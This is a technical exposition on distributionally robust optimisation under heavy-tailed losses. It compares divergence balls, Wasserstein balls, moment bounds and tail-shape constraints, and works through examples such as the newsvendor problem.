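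| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | finite | finite | finite only if α > 2 |
| Reversed chi-squared | (u − 1)²/u | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Hellinger | (√u − 1)² | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Burg entropy | u − 1 − log u | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The last three functions grow only linearly, like total variation, so they give an infinite worst-case risk for every reference distribution with unbounded losses. Cressie–Read divergences with s below 1 fail for the same reason. Some authors use "chi-squared" for (u − 1)² and others for (u − 1)²/u, and under heavy tails this choice can determine whether the worst-case risk is finite.

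### Which tails does a ball contain?

A decision-maker who fears that her model understates the tail needs an ambiguity set that contains distributions with heavier tails. A finite worst case is not enough, because the worst case is also finite over a set that excludes every plausible alternative.

Suppose P has tail index α and Q has a smaller one, α′. Their likelihood ratio grows like x^(α−α′), and its s-th power has a finite mean under P when s(α − α′) < α. So a ball of power s contains tail indices down to, but not including,

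α(s − 1)/s.

Kruse and colleagues prove this in terms of densities. The result agrees with the rule for finiteness, since every distribution in the ball has a finite mean when α(s − 1)/s is above 1. A chi-squared ball around L contains distributions with tail indices down to 1.5, so some of them have infinite variance. The distribution with the largest mean has a tail index of 2, because its likelihood ratio grows in proportion to L.

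A larger s makes the set more restrictive. As s goes to infinity, the divergence only caps the likelihood ratio, which gives CVaR again, and no distribution in the ball has a heavier tail than P. Jin and colleagues test the effect of s in a small simulation where the true losses have a tail index of 2 and the reference distribution has a tail index of 2.2. By the formula above, a ball of power s can contain the true distribution only if s is below 11, so they compare s = 3 with s = 11.

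The true CVaR over the worst 2.5% of losses is 12.6. From samples of 500, the median robust estimate at r = 0.05 was 13.3 with s = 3 and 10.2 with s = 11. Doubling the radius with s = 11 raised the estimate only to 10.4. A much larger radius would raise it above the true value, but the set would still not contain the distribution she was worried about.

The choice is harder with a lognormal reference. Its tail is heavier than exponential but lighter than any power, so a Kullback–Leibler ball gives an infinite worst case. A chi-squared ball gives a finite one, but it contains no power tails, and the heaviest lognormal tails it contains have a log-variance just under twice that of the reference. Kruse and colleagues find the same problem for Weibull distributions with shape parameter below 1. This matters in practice because standard models of insurance and operational losses are often lognormal,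 and limited data can seldom rule out a power tail.

Even when a power divergence suits the reference distribution, it can give very conservative estimates of rare-event risk. Deo shows that worst-case CVaR then grows faster than the reference CVaR as the level becomes more extreme.

### Why a sample hides the problem

When the reference is an empirical distribution, the worst-case risk over a Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared ball is always finite, because every Q in the ball reweights the n observed losses and the risk cannot exceed the largest of them. The dual formula is also finite, since its exponential moment becomes an average of n finite numbers.

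Once the ball is large enough to include distributions that put all the probability on a single observation, the worst-case risk equals the largest loss in the sample, and increasing the radius further changes nothing. The method then minimises that largest loss. With n equally weighted observations, this happens at a radius of log n for Kullback–Leibler divergence and n − 1 for chi-squared divergence. For n = 100, these radii are 4.6 and 99.

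The same happens if P is a heavy-tailed model but the software replaces it with simulated draws. Chen and colleagues reached this limit in their stock-ordering experiment, where they simulated demand from a fitted Student-t model. One of the Kullback–Leibler methods gave the same results at radii of 5 and 10, which a user could easily mistake for stability.

At small radii, the sample estimate looks reasonable. With r = 0.01, applying the dual formula to a typical sample of a million draws of L gives a worst-case mean of roughly 1.7, even though the true value over the Kullback–Leibler ball around L is infinite. More draws will eventually raise the estimate, but only as fast as the largest draw grows.

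Jin and colleagues show that sample estimates of worst-case risk can be erratic when the true value is infinite. They estimated worst-case CVaR over the worst 2.5% of losses, with r = 0.05 and a reference distribution whose tail index was 2.2. The Kullback–Leibler estimate was 19.3 with 2,500 draws and 44.5 with 3,000. When they used *importance sampling*, which takes more draws from the tail and reweights them, the estimate rose from 186 with 2,500 draws to 1,401 with 3,000. For a power divergence with s = 3, where the true value is finite, the importance-sampling estimates stayed between 21.4 and 22.3 throughout.

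Ordinary sampling gave a poor estimate even when the worst case was finite. With 6,000 draws, it gave 16.0 for the power divergence, well below the importance-sampling figure of 21.8. A stable result is therefore weak evidence that the worst case is finite, and it is safer to check the moment condition on the model before simulating from it. The Kullback–Leibler value computed from data may still be useful for estimating the ordinary expected loss, though not for measuring the worst case around a heavy-tailed model.

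### Matching the divergence to the reference

One way to deal with a lognormal reference is to cut off its tail at some high level. Kruse and colleagues object that the level is arbitrary, and they instead change the divergence. Suppose the reference density falls like exp(−Φ(x)), with Φ increasing. For large u they set

φ(u) ≈ a u [Φ⁻¹(log u)]^k,

where a is a constant and k > 1 is a moment order that the user chooses. For small u they keep the Kullback–Leibler function and join the two pieces smoothly.

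If Q has a much heavier tail than P, its likelihood ratio at a large loss x grows almost like 1/p(x), which is about exp(Φ(x)). Taking the logarithm and then Φ⁻¹ recovers x, so each unit of probability moved to x adds about x^k to the divergence but only x to the expected loss. Since k is above 1, the added divergence grows faster with x than the added expected loss.

For a lognormal loss whose logarithm has variance 1/2, Φ(x) is (log x)² and the tailored function is proportional to u exp(k√(log u)). This grows faster than the Kullback–Leibler function u log u and slower than the power-divergence function u^s for any s above 1. Kruse and colleagues prove, under regularity conditions, that the resulting balls include distributions with a finite moment of order k and exclude those with power tails of index below k. They also prove that the worst-case mean is finite for lognormal and heavy-tailed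 Weibull reference distributions.

The worst-case distribution has a lighter tail than the heaviest-tailed members of the ball. If the reference distribution is lognormal, the worst-case tail is also of lognormal type, with the log-variance multiplied by 1/(1 − 1/k²), which is an increase of one third for k = 2.

Jin and colleagues build a similar divergence from the other end, by choosing the conjugate φ* so that the finiteness criterion holds. If the logarithm of the loss has standard deviation σ under P, they let φ*(y) grow like

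y exp( (log y)² / (2σ²k²) ).

The lognormal density falls like exp(−(log x)²/(2σ²)), which is fast enough to keep the worst-case risk finite as long as k is above 1. Their balls include and exclude the same kinds of tail as those of Kruse and colleagues. Their practical advantage is that φ* has an explicit formula, and the dual problem uses φ* rather than φ. Computing the worst-case CVaR of a fixed decision from simulated draws is then a convex problem in three variables.

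Both constructions require the user to know how the tail of the reference distribution decays, including its parameters. If P is a fitted model, the user knows this by definition, but an empirical distribution has no tail to match. Jin and colleagues show that when the loss depends on several risk factors, knowing the tail of each factor separately can be enough, provided the loss grows no faster than linearly in them.

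The user also has to choose k, and this choice is an assumption about the true distribution. Suppose the reference is lognormal but the true losses have a tail index of 1.5. A ball with k = 1.4 can contain the true distribution if its radius is large enough, but a ball with k = 2 excludes it at any radius, even though the worst-case risk over that ball is also finite. The user cannot determine from a finite sample which moments of the true distribution exist.

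Kruse and colleagues think a risk engineer usually has some idea of a realistic k but will find the radius r harder to choose. In their example, which uses a Weibull model of solar particle events, different pairs of k and r give the same worst-case mean.

The radius r also affects decisions. Jin and colleagues consider a shopkeeper who faces lognormal demand and minimises CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes. She orders 4.2 units without robustness. With their tailored divergence and k = 2, she orders 4.5 units at r = 0.001, 8.9 at r = 0.1 and 19.1 at r = 0.5.

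### One divergence inside another

Jin and colleagues aim to match the ambiguity set to the risk measure as well as to the reference distribution. Many risk measures are worst-case expectations defined by a divergence. CVaR is one example, and its divergence caps the likelihood ratio. Robust CVaR therefore uses two divergences. The outer one limits how far Q may be from the reference P, and the inner one defines the risk measure under Q. Whether the worst-case risk is finite depends on the composition of the two divergences' conjugates. For CVaR the inner conjugate grows linearly, so the level β does not affect finiteness.

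The *entropic risk measure*, (1/c) log E[exp(c f_x)] for some c > 0, is much more sensitive. Its inner conjugate grows exponentially, so the measure is infinite for any loss with a power tail, even without ambiguity, and no choice of outer divergence can make it finite. With a normal reference distribution the measure is finite, but its worst case over a Kullback–Leibler ball around that reference is infinite.

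Users can also compose divergences. For Weibull references with tails lighter than exponential, Jin and colleagues suggest composing Kullback–Leibler with a power divergence. Both functions are simple, and together they give a richer set than either alone.

Stacking divergence balls needs care under heavy tails, because each layer makes the set larger. A chi-squared ball around L contains distributions with tail index 1.6. These have finite means but infinite variances, so a second chi-squared ball around any of them has an infinite worst case. In terms of conjugates, squaring twice gives a fourth power, so the loss would need a tail index above 4 for the worst case to be finite. Checking each layer separately can give the wrong answer, so anyone who composes divergences needs to know the tail of the reference well enough to check the composed condition.

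## When does a Wasserstein ball keep worst-case risk finite?

A Wasserstein ball limits how far probability mass can move from the reference distribution P, but not the factor by which a rare loss can become more likely. Whether the worst-case risk is finite therefore depends mainly on the loss function. For a ball of order p, finite worst-case risk requires that the loss grow no faster than distance to the power p.

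### The growth condition

The worst-case risk has a dual formula:

sup over Q of E_Q[f_x] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr^p + E_P[ sup over ξ of ( f_x(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ′‖^p ) ] },

where ξ′ follows P. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, prove it for every order p ≥ 1 and every reference distribution with a finite moment of order p.

The variable λ is the price of transport. For each starting point ξ′, the inner supremum is the largest loss at any destination ξ, net of the cost of getting there. If the loss grows faster than distance to the power p, the net loss has no upper limit at any price, and the worst-case risk is infinite for every positive radius. Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2020), in *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls*, give an exact test. When P has a finite moment of order p, the worst-case risk is finite if and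 only if

f_x(ξ) ≤ c (1 + ‖ξ − ξ₀‖^p) for all ξ,

for some constant c and some fixed point ξ₀.

Suppose the outcome has the distribution of L and the loss is the outcome squared, which has a mean of 3. A ball of order 1 and radius r lets us move a small probability mass η up by r/η, because the resulting distribution is at a Wasserstein distance of exactly r. The move adds at least η(r/η)² = r²/η to the expected loss. With r = 0.1, moving a thousandth of the probability by 100 adds at least 10, and moving a millionth by 100,000 adds at least 10,000. The increase grows without bound as η shrinks, so the worst-case risk is infinite.

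At order 2, the same mass can travel only r/√η, and the squared distance contributes r² however small η is. The triangle inequality for the Wasserstein distance gives a bound for every Q in the ball:

(E_Q[ξ²])^(1/2) ≤ (E_P[ξ²])^(1/2) + r.

For L, the right-hand side is √3 + 0.1, so the worst-case risk is at most (√3 + 0.1)² ≈ 3.36. Multiplying every outcome by about 1.058 uses the whole radius and reaches this bound.

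For some losses, the worst case is finite even if P doesn't meet the moment requirement. If P has a tail index of 1.5, its second moment is infinite, but an order-2 ball around it still gives a finite worst case for a linear loss. The expected squared loss is infinite under P itself, so its worst case is infinite for any radius.

Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) state in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* that, for more general transport costs, worst-case risk is finite if the loss grows no faster than the cost. Gao and Kleywegt note that total variation is the Wasserstein distance obtained when the transport cost is 1 for every move, however long. Because this cost never exceeds 1, total variation balls keep worst-case risk finite only for bounded losses.

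### Losses with a limited slope

A loss is *Lipschitz* with constant K if moving the outcome by a distance d changes the loss by at most Kd. For any plan π that moves P to Q,

E_Q[f_x] − E_P[f_x] = E_π[f_x(ξ) − f_x(ξ′)] ≤ K E_π[‖ξ − ξ′‖].

Using the optimal transport plan shows that, over a ball of order 1, the worst-case risk is at most E_P[f_x] + Kr. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) extends this bound to every order p > 1, because W_1 never exceeds W_p. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that the bound is exact at order 1 when the loss is convex, the outcome is unrestricted and K is the smallest valid Lipschitz constant.

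If K depends on the decision, the extra term penalises decisions that make the loss steep. *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chen and Paschalidis, 2017) applies this to linear regression with absolute error. If b is the vector of coefficients and distance is Euclidean, the robust problem is to minimise the average absolute error plus r√(1 + ‖b‖²). This is a familiar kind of penalised regression, where the radius r is the strength of the penalty.

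For the shopkeeper, K is 8, the cost of each unit short, whatever quantity she buys. With a Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius r, her worst-case risk is finite and equals her expected cost plus 8r. The 8r is the same for every quantity, so the best quantity stays at 1.54 for every radius. With a ball of order 2, the best quantity rises by about 0.51r, to 1.59 when r = 0.1.

### A worst case that no distribution attains

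Even when the worst-case risk is finite, there may be no distribution in the ball that attains it. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with a loss that is zero up to a threshold and then rises with slope 1, such as the payout of a reinsurer who covers the part of a claim above 10. Suppose the reference distribution puts all its probability on a claim of zero, and the ball has order 1 and radius 1.

Moving a mass η to a claim of 1/η uses the whole radius and gives an expected payment of

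η(1/η − 10) = 1 − 10η.

This is 0.9 when η is 1%, 0.99 when η is 0.1%, and 0.99999 when η is one in a million. The supremum is 1, but no distribution reaches it, because moving a unit of mass a distance D uses D of the allowed transport and adds at most D − 10 to the expected payment. As η shrinks, the distributions converge to the reference distribution, under which the reinsurer pays nothing. An analyst therefore has no single worst-case distribution to inspect, only a sequence of distributions with ever rarer and larger claims.

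Yue and colleagues prove that some distribution in the ball attains the worst case if the loss grows no faster than distance raised to a power strictly below p. At order 2, with the same radius, the reinsurer's worst-case payment is only 0.025, which comes from moving 0.25% of the probability to a claim of 20.

Gao and Kleywegt show that when P is the empirical distribution of n observations and a worst-case distribution exists, there is one supported on at most n + 1 points. Each observation's probability mass sits at a single point in this distribution, except that one observation's mass may be split between two points.

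### Contamination has to travel

Because far-away mass is expensive, a Wasserstein ball contains only limited forms of contamination. *Power one sequential tests exist for weakly compact 𝒫 against 𝒫ᶜ* (2026) derives a bound on the probability that any Q in the ball can place beyond a distance R from a fixed point ξ₀:

Q(‖ξ − ξ₀‖ > R) ≤ ( (E_P[‖ξ − ξ₀‖^p])^(1/p) + r )^p / R^p.

For L with r = 0.1, measured from zero, this limits the probability of exceeding one million to at most 1.6 in a million at order 1 and 3.4 in a trillion at order 2. The forward contamination set with ε = 1% allows a probability of one in a hundred.

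The same penalty on moving mass over long distances leaves the decision-maker exposed if the contamination is real. At order 1, a contaminated distribution (1 − ε)P + εR is at a distance of ε W_1(R, P) from P. With ε = 1% and a radius of r = 0.1, the ball contains this distribution only if the contaminating mass lies within an average distance of 10 from P. Contamination at a distance of 1,000 would need a radius of 10, and no finite radius is enough if the contamination may be anywhere.

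Training contamination is harder to handle because the ball is centred on the damaged data. Suppose 99 losses average 1.5 and a clerk has recorded the hundredth as 4,000 instead of a typical value. Ignoring sampling error, the clean distribution is about 40 away from the data at order 1. The sample average is 41.5, so a ball just large enough to contain the clean distribution gives a worst-case mean of about 81. The transport cost does not reduce the influence of the error, which adds about 40 to the worst-case mean through the sample average and about another 40 through the radius.

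Chen and Paschalidis nevertheless recommend a Wasserstein ball for regression with outliers. In their illustration, clean data are spread evenly over ten points from 0.1 to 1, and outliers fall at 1 or 2 with equal probability. As long as outliers make up less than half the data, the mixture is closer to the clean distribution than to the outlying one, so a ball of suitable radius around the mixture includes the first and excludes the second. But these outliers are close to the clean data, so with 10% of them the clean distribution is only about 0.095 from the mixture. Moving the outliers at 2 to 2,000 would raise that distance to about 100, and a ball of that radius would add 100 to the worst-case risk of any convex loss with slope 1. Even when the ball excludes the outlying distribution, the outliers remain in the distribution at its centre.

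Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2021), in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, find the same sensitivity in the Wasserstein distance itself. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) uses a distance that allows for removing a share of outlying mass. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue for treating contaminated training data separately from later shifts in conditions.

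### Choosing the order

A higher order p keeps the worst-case risk finite for faster-growing losses, but a ball around the empirical distribution then excludes more of the heavy-tailed distributions. The empirical distribution has finite moments of every order, so every distribution in an order-p ball around it has a finite moment of order p. If the true tail index is below p, the ball excludes the true distribution at every radius.

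Order infinity is the extreme case, in which no probability mass can move farther than r. Kuhn and colleagues show that, when the set of outcomes is closed and bounded, the worst-case risk is the expected value of the largest loss within distance r of each outcome. Machine-learning researchers use the same objective to train neural networks to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs. The table compares the orders for r = 0.1, with the first two results computed around L itself.

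| Order | Worst-case mean of L | Worst-case mean of L² | What a ball around a sample can contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | infinite | power tails with index above 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.36 | power tails with index above 2 |
| Infinity | 1.6 | 3.31 | bounded outcomes only |

Gao and Kleywegt advise using an order p at least as high as the growth of the loss requires. For a loss that grows like the k-th power of the outcome, with k at least 1, setting p = k excludes no distribution under which the expected loss is finite. A higher order excludes some of these distributions. For example, an order-3 ball around a sample from L cannot contain L, even though a linear or squared loss has a finite mean under L.

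A poor choice of order can be hard to detect from a sample. With a squared loss and a true tail index of 1.5, the worst case over an order-2 ball around any sample is finite, but the average squared outcome grows roughly like n^(1/3) with the sample size n, so it is about ten times larger when there is a thousand times more data.

An order above the minimum can also be preferable, because at the same radius a higher-order ball lies inside a lower-order one. Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that an order-1 ball may contain distributions far more dispersed than the data, but that balls of order 2 and above exclude distributions with infinite variance. They propose measuring a transport plan by the CVaR of the distance moved instead of its average. At r = 0.1, averaging over the largest 5% of distances lets a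 thousandth of the probability move by 5, compared with 100 at order 1, and the ball can still contain distributions with infinite variance. For squared losses, however, the worst-case risk is still infinite. The average over the largest fraction β of distances is at most the overall average divided by β, so the new ball contains an order-1 ball of radius βr, over which the worst-case risk is already infinite.

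Chen and Paschalidis reject Wasserstein orders above 1 for absolute error, arguing that the loss's growth rate relative to distance is then zero and the ball has no effect. This is a mistake, because a ball of radius r allows every outcome to move by r at every order, which raises the mean of a linear loss with slope 1 by r.

If outcomes are known to be independent, a ball of lower order can keep the worst case finite. Suppose a loss is the product of two independent outcomes with the same distribution. An order-1 ball over pairs of outcomes gives an infinite worst case, because both outcomes can grow together, which makes their product grow quadratically. Kharitenko and colleagues restrict the ball to distributions under which the two outcomes are independent and identically distributed. The expected product is then the square of the mean, so for L with r = 0.1 it is at most 1.6² = 2.56.

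### Are Wasserstein balls the safe choice?

The usual argument for Wasserstein balls is that they account for how far apart outcomes are. Gao and Kleywegt compare the grey-level distribution of a low-contrast photograph with those of the true image and an image that is far too dark. The dark image is closer to the photograph in Kullback–Leibler divergence (2.33, against 5.05 for the true image), but the true image is closer in order-1 Wasserstein distance (30.7, against 84.0 for the dark image). This is a good argument for taking distance into account, but it is no evidence about unbounded losses, because grey levels run from 0 to 255.

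For unbounded losses, the answer depends on the combination of tail and loss:

| Reference distribution and loss | Kullback–Leibler | Chi-squared | Wasserstein, order 1 | Wasserstein, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power tail of index 1.5, loss ξ | infinite | infinite | finite | finite |
| Normal, loss ξ² | finite | finite | infinite | finite |
| Power tail of index 3, loss ξ² | infinite | infinite | infinite | finite |
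| Normal, loss exp(ξ) | infinite | finite | infinite | infinite |

The advice holds best for losses of limited slope. Their worst-case risk is finite whenever their mean under P is finite, and the bound Kr does not depend on the tail index. For squared losses, the worst-case risk over an order-1 ball is infinite even around a normal distribution, though it is finite over both divergence balls.

The last row also depends on how the analyst describes the outcome. If ξ is the logarithm of a price and the loss is the price, the loss grows exponentially in ξ and no finite order keeps the worst-case risk finite. If ξ is the price, the loss is linear and order 1 is enough. This change of scale does not affect divergence balls, because it leaves likelihood ratios unchanged.

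A finite worst-case risk can still be far too large for decisions about rare events. Adding 100 to the worst 0.1% of values of L moves the distribution by 0.1 in order-1 Wasserstein distance and raises the CVaR at that level from 15 to 115. The worst-case risk is very sensitive to the radius, which is hard to choose from a heavy-tailed sample.

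## How do moment and shape constraints bound the tail?

A moment constraint limits the average of some power of the loss. If the power is above 1, the contribution of rare events to the expected loss shrinks to zero as their probability does, even though individual losses can be arbitrarily large. Assumptions about the shape of the tail, such as a density that is decreasing or convex beyond some threshold, can further lower the bound on this contribution, but these assumptions alone do not keep the worst-case expectation of an unbounded loss finite.

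### The basic inequality

Take a non-negative loss f, a distribution Q and an event A. For any k above 1, Hölder's inequality gives

E_Q[f 1_A] ≤ (E_Q[f^k])^(1/k) × Q(A)^(1 − 1/k),

where 1_A equals 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. The left side is the part of the expected loss that comes from A. The first factor on the right is the *moment norm* of order k, and a moment bound is a limit on it.

Suppose A has probability 0.01 and the second-moment norm is at most 2, so that E_Q[f²] is at most 4. Then A contributes at most 2 × √0.01 = 0.2 to the expected loss. A distribution that puts probability 0.01 on a loss of 20 and the rest on zero reaches this limit, since 0.01 × 20² = 4 and 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. Larger losses can contribute less under the same constraint. For a loss of 40, the moment bound allows a probability of at most 0.0025, which contributes 0.1.

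The same constraint makes the worst-case mean finite for the forward contamination set. Suppose 1% of an arbitrary distribution is mixed into the running example L, and the mixture must have a second moment of at most 4. The clean 99% contributes 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 to the second moment, which leaves 1.03 for the contamination. The contamination can then add at most √(0.01 × 1.03), or about 0.10, to the mean, so the worst-case mean is 0.99 × 1.5 + 0.10 ≈ 1.59. As the contamination fraction ε shrinks to zero, the worst-case mean now converges to 1.5, the mean of L.

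The order k determines how fast the limit shrinks as the event becomes rarer. With a norm of 2 and a probability of 0.01, the limit is 0.43 for k = 1.5, 0.2 for k = 2 and 0.093 for k = 3. At k = 1 the exponent is zero, so the limit stays at 2 however rare the event. As k goes to infinity, the norm becomes the largest possible loss and the inequality reduces to ε times that loss, so assuming a bounded loss is the strictest kind of moment bound.

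If the moment bound is on the outcome instead of the loss, the result also depends on how fast the loss grows with the outcome. For a squared loss, a bound on the outcome's second moment bounds only the first moment of the loss, which is the case k = 1 again. Making the contribution of rare events negligible then requires a bound on an outcome moment of order above 2. For a bulk set that leaves probability γ outside, setting Q(A) = γ in the inequality limits how much the losses outside the set can add to the expected loss.

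### Scarf's newsvendor

In Scarf's model the shopkeeper knows only the mean m and the standard deviation σ of demand ξ, and that demand is not negative. Her expected shortage if she orders x is E_Q[max(ξ − x, 0)]. To find its worst case, write

max(ξ − x, 0) = ½ (|ξ − x| + ξ − x).

The mean of ξ − x is m − x under every distribution in the set. By Hölder's inequality with k = 2, the mean of |ξ − x| is at most the square root of E_Q[(ξ − x)²], which is σ² + (x − m)². Hence

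sup over Q of E_Q[max(ξ − x, 0)] = ½ ( √(σ² + (x − m)²) − (x − m) ).

The two sides are equal because some distribution in the set puts all demand on two points equally far from x, one above it and one below. The lower point must be non-negative, so the formula holds for x ≥ (m² + σ²)/(2m).

With a shortage cost of 8 and a holding cost of 3, the cost of an order is 3(x − ξ) + 11 max(ξ − x, 0). Let z = (x − m)/σ be the distance of the order from the mean, in standard deviations. The worst-case expected cost is then

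σ ( 5.5 √(1 + z²) − 2.5 z ),

and setting the derivative to zero gives z = 5/√96, or about 0.51. She orders the mean plus 0.51 standard deviations, and the worst-case cost is √24 σ, about 4.9σ.

She orders 1.94 if she knows only the mean and variance of L, compared with 1.54 if she knows that demand follows L. The larger order raises her expected cost under L from 2.44 to 2.78.

With the same mean and variance and a holding cost of 3, the model's optimal order is zero once the shortage cost is below 1, even though demand under L is never less than 1. This is because the mean and variance alone also allow a distribution in which demand is zero with probability 1/4.

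### One heavy-tailed demand behind every order

The worst-case demand distribution for an order of 1.94 puts probability 8/11 on a demand of 0.97 and 3/11 on a demand of 2.91. No shopkeeper would expect demand to take only these two values, and neither value is extreme. Critics, including Wang, Glynn and Ye, call such worst cases unrealistic and suspect that the resulting decision guards against the wrong thing.

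Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, reply that the order is what matters, and that a much more plausible demand leads to the same order. Under any single distribution, the expected shortage is the area under the tail probabilities beyond x, so its slope at x is −P(ξ > x). The worst-case shortage is also a convex, decreasing function of x. Reading its slope in the same way defines a distribution F* whose ordinary expected shortage equals the worst-case shortage at every x. For Scarf's model, in the range where the formula above holds,

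P*(ξ > w) = ½ ( 1 − (w − m)/√(σ² + (w − m)²) ),

which is close to σ²/(4w²) for large w. This is the tail of a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom; F* moves all the lower values to zero. Its tail index is 2 and its variance is infinite, so F* lies outside the set of distributions from which it came. Earlier authors had noticed this for Scarf's two moments.

Das and colleagues extend this result to the kth moment for any k above 1 (they write α for k). If the mean and the kth moment are known, F* has a regularly varying tail with index k, and its kth moment is infinite. The robust order quantity is optimal for F* whatever the shortage and holding costs.

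The power law is easier to derive when only the k-th moment m_k is known. For a large order x, the worst-case demand equals some level y with probability p and is zero otherwise, where p y^k = m_k. The expected shortage, p(y − x), is largest at y = kx/(k − 1), which is twice the order when k = 2. At this y, the shortage is proportional to x^(−(k−1)) and its slope is proportional to x^(−k). Each order has a different worst-case distribution, and a single distribution that is as bad as these at every order needs a power tail. Das and colleagues prove the result when the mean is also known by bounding the worst-case shortage above and below and showing that the ratio of the bounds tends to one.

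This answers the complaint about two-point distributions. Whether the order is too cautious is a separate matter, because F* has a heavier tail than demand with a finite moment of order k can have. The difference grows as shortages become more expensive and the shopkeeper accepts a smaller chance of running out:

| Accepted chance of a shortage | Order if demand is known to follow L | Robust order from mean and variance | Robust order from mean and moment of order 2.9 |
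|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 11 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 15.2 | 22 |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 435 | 240 |

The last column starts out worse because L is close to having an infinite moment of order 2.9. That moment is 30, which allows large spikes at moderate order quantities. The column does better only far into the tail, where the robust order quantity grows as the inverse of the chance to the power 1/2.9 instead of 1/2. Das and colleagues found a similar crossing for lognormal demand when they compared moments of order 5 and 8. In their numerical tests, the robust order quantity outperformed the ordinary one at high service levels after slight heavy-tailed contamination.

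### Tails with a known shape

The spikes in these worst cases suggest a further restriction, since most analysts would expect the density of a loss to fall steadily beyond some point, without a sudden concentration at twice the order. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (Lam and Mottet, 2015) assumes that the density is convex beyond a threshold a. All the common parametric families, from the normal to the Pareto, satisfy this far enough into the tail.

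Three numbers connect the tail to the rest of the distribution: the density d at the threshold, its slope −c there, and the probability q of exceeding the threshold. A convex tail density can only flatten out, so its slope rises from −c or above towards zero. Dividing the slope by c and adding 1 gives a function that rises to 1, which is the cumulative distribution function of some non-negative variable U. Integrating back,

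density at a + u = c E[max(U − u, 0)].

The tail is thus a mixture of triangles, and U is how far each one extends. The known density at the threshold fixes E[U] = d/c, and the known tail probability fixes E[U²] = 2q/c. The search over tail densities therefore becomes a search over distributions of U with two known moments, as in Scarf's model. For a bounded objective, Lam and Mottet show that either a density with at most three straight pieces attains the worst case or a sequence of such densities approaches it. If the objective first rises and then falls, two pieces are enough.

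For L with the threshold at 2, the density is 0.1875, the slope is −0.375 and the tail probability is 0.125. Consider the probability of a loss between 10 and 11:

| What is assumed beyond 2 | Largest probability of a loss between 10 and 11 |
|---|---|
| nothing about the shape | 0.125 |
| decreasing density | 0.0139 |
| convex density, with known slope at 2 | 0.0049 |
| the true distribution, L | 0.00025 |

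The second row follows from an example in *On Optimization over Tail Distributions* (Mottet and Lam, 2017). If the tail density cannot increase, the worst case spreads the whole tail probability evenly from the threshold to the far end of the interval.

In practice d, c and q are estimates. Lam and Mottet replace them with joint confidence limits, and the resulting bound holds with the same confidence if the tail is convex. A higher threshold tightens the bound but leaves fewer observations for estimating the slope.

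In a test on 100 lognormal samples of 200 observations each, the convex bound on the probability of a value between 4 and 5 averaged 0.0103, compared with a true probability of 0.0021. It covered the true probability in 94 samples. The upper limit from a fitted generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for excesses over a threshold, covered it in 62. For values between 9 and 10, the convex bound covered the true probability in every sample, but it averaged about 660 times that probability.

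On Danish fire insurance data, the bound on the expected payout of a contract covering losses between 50 and 200 million kroner was 1.99 million, while the upper limit from the fitted Pareto model was 0.23 million. Only seven losses exceeded 50 million, so it is hard to tell from the data which figure is closer to the true value.

### When the worst case still escapes to infinity

Convexity still allows much of the tail probability to lie arbitrarily far out. The tangent to the density at 2 cuts off a triangle of area d²/(2c), or 0.047. A convex density cannot fall below this tangent, so at least 0.047 of the probability must lie near the threshold. The remaining 0.078 of the tail probability can form a strip of any length, provided that it is thin enough. The bound on the probability of a loss above 10 is therefore 0.078, although the true probability is 0.001, and the bound is the same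 for a loss above a million.

A longer strip has a larger mean. Lam and Mottet prove that if the tail holds more probability than the triangle, the worst-case expectation is infinite for any loss that grows at least as fast as some positive power of the outcome, such as its square root.

Mottet and Lam combine moment constraints with shape constraints on the tail density. A decreasing density is a mixture of uniform densities that start at the threshold, one that is also convex is a mixture of triangular densities, and conditions on higher derivatives give smoother pieces. Averaging the loss and the constraints over each piece turns the problem into one of choosing the distribution of the pieces' lengths, subject only to moment constraints.

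When the loss grows like a power of the outcome, the worst case is finite, under regularity conditions, if that power is at most the order of the highest constrained moment, and infinite if it is greater. Averaging over blocks or triangles changes the powers of the loss and the moment by the same amount, so shape constraints do not affect this condition.

At equality, the worst case is finite, but it may be a limit that no distribution attains, as for the reinsurer with a Wasserstein ball of order 1. Part of the highest constrained moment then comes from a probability that shrinks to zero as its location moves to infinity, so an algorithm that looks for the worst location keeps moving outwards. Mottet and Lam add a variable for this part of the moment and include its limiting contribution in the objective. The rest of the search then takes place on a bounded interval.

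Adding a shape constraint to a moment bound tightens the tail bound by a constant factor. Let B be the largest allowed second moment of the overshoot, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the threshold. For large t, the probability of an overshoot above t can be as high as B/t² without a shape constraint, 0.44 B/t² with a decreasing density and 0.375 B/t² with a convex one.

A simulation by Mottet and Lam shows gains of about this size. They used 500 observations to bound a probability whose true value was 0.0001. Their best bounds were 0.0020 without a shape constraint, 0.0008 with a decreasing density and 0.0007 with a convex one. They chose the best combination of constraints by comparing the results with the true value, which a user could not do.

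### A claim about losses nobody has seen

The main objection to a moment bound is that it assumes much of what the decision-maker needs to know. Mixing a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of one million into L raises the second moment from 3 to about a million. The moment norm rises from 1.7 to 1,000, and the most that a 1% event can contribute to the expected loss rises from 0.17 to 100. Yet 9,999 out of 10,000 samples of size 100 contain no trace of the change, so a bound estimated from one of them would miss it.

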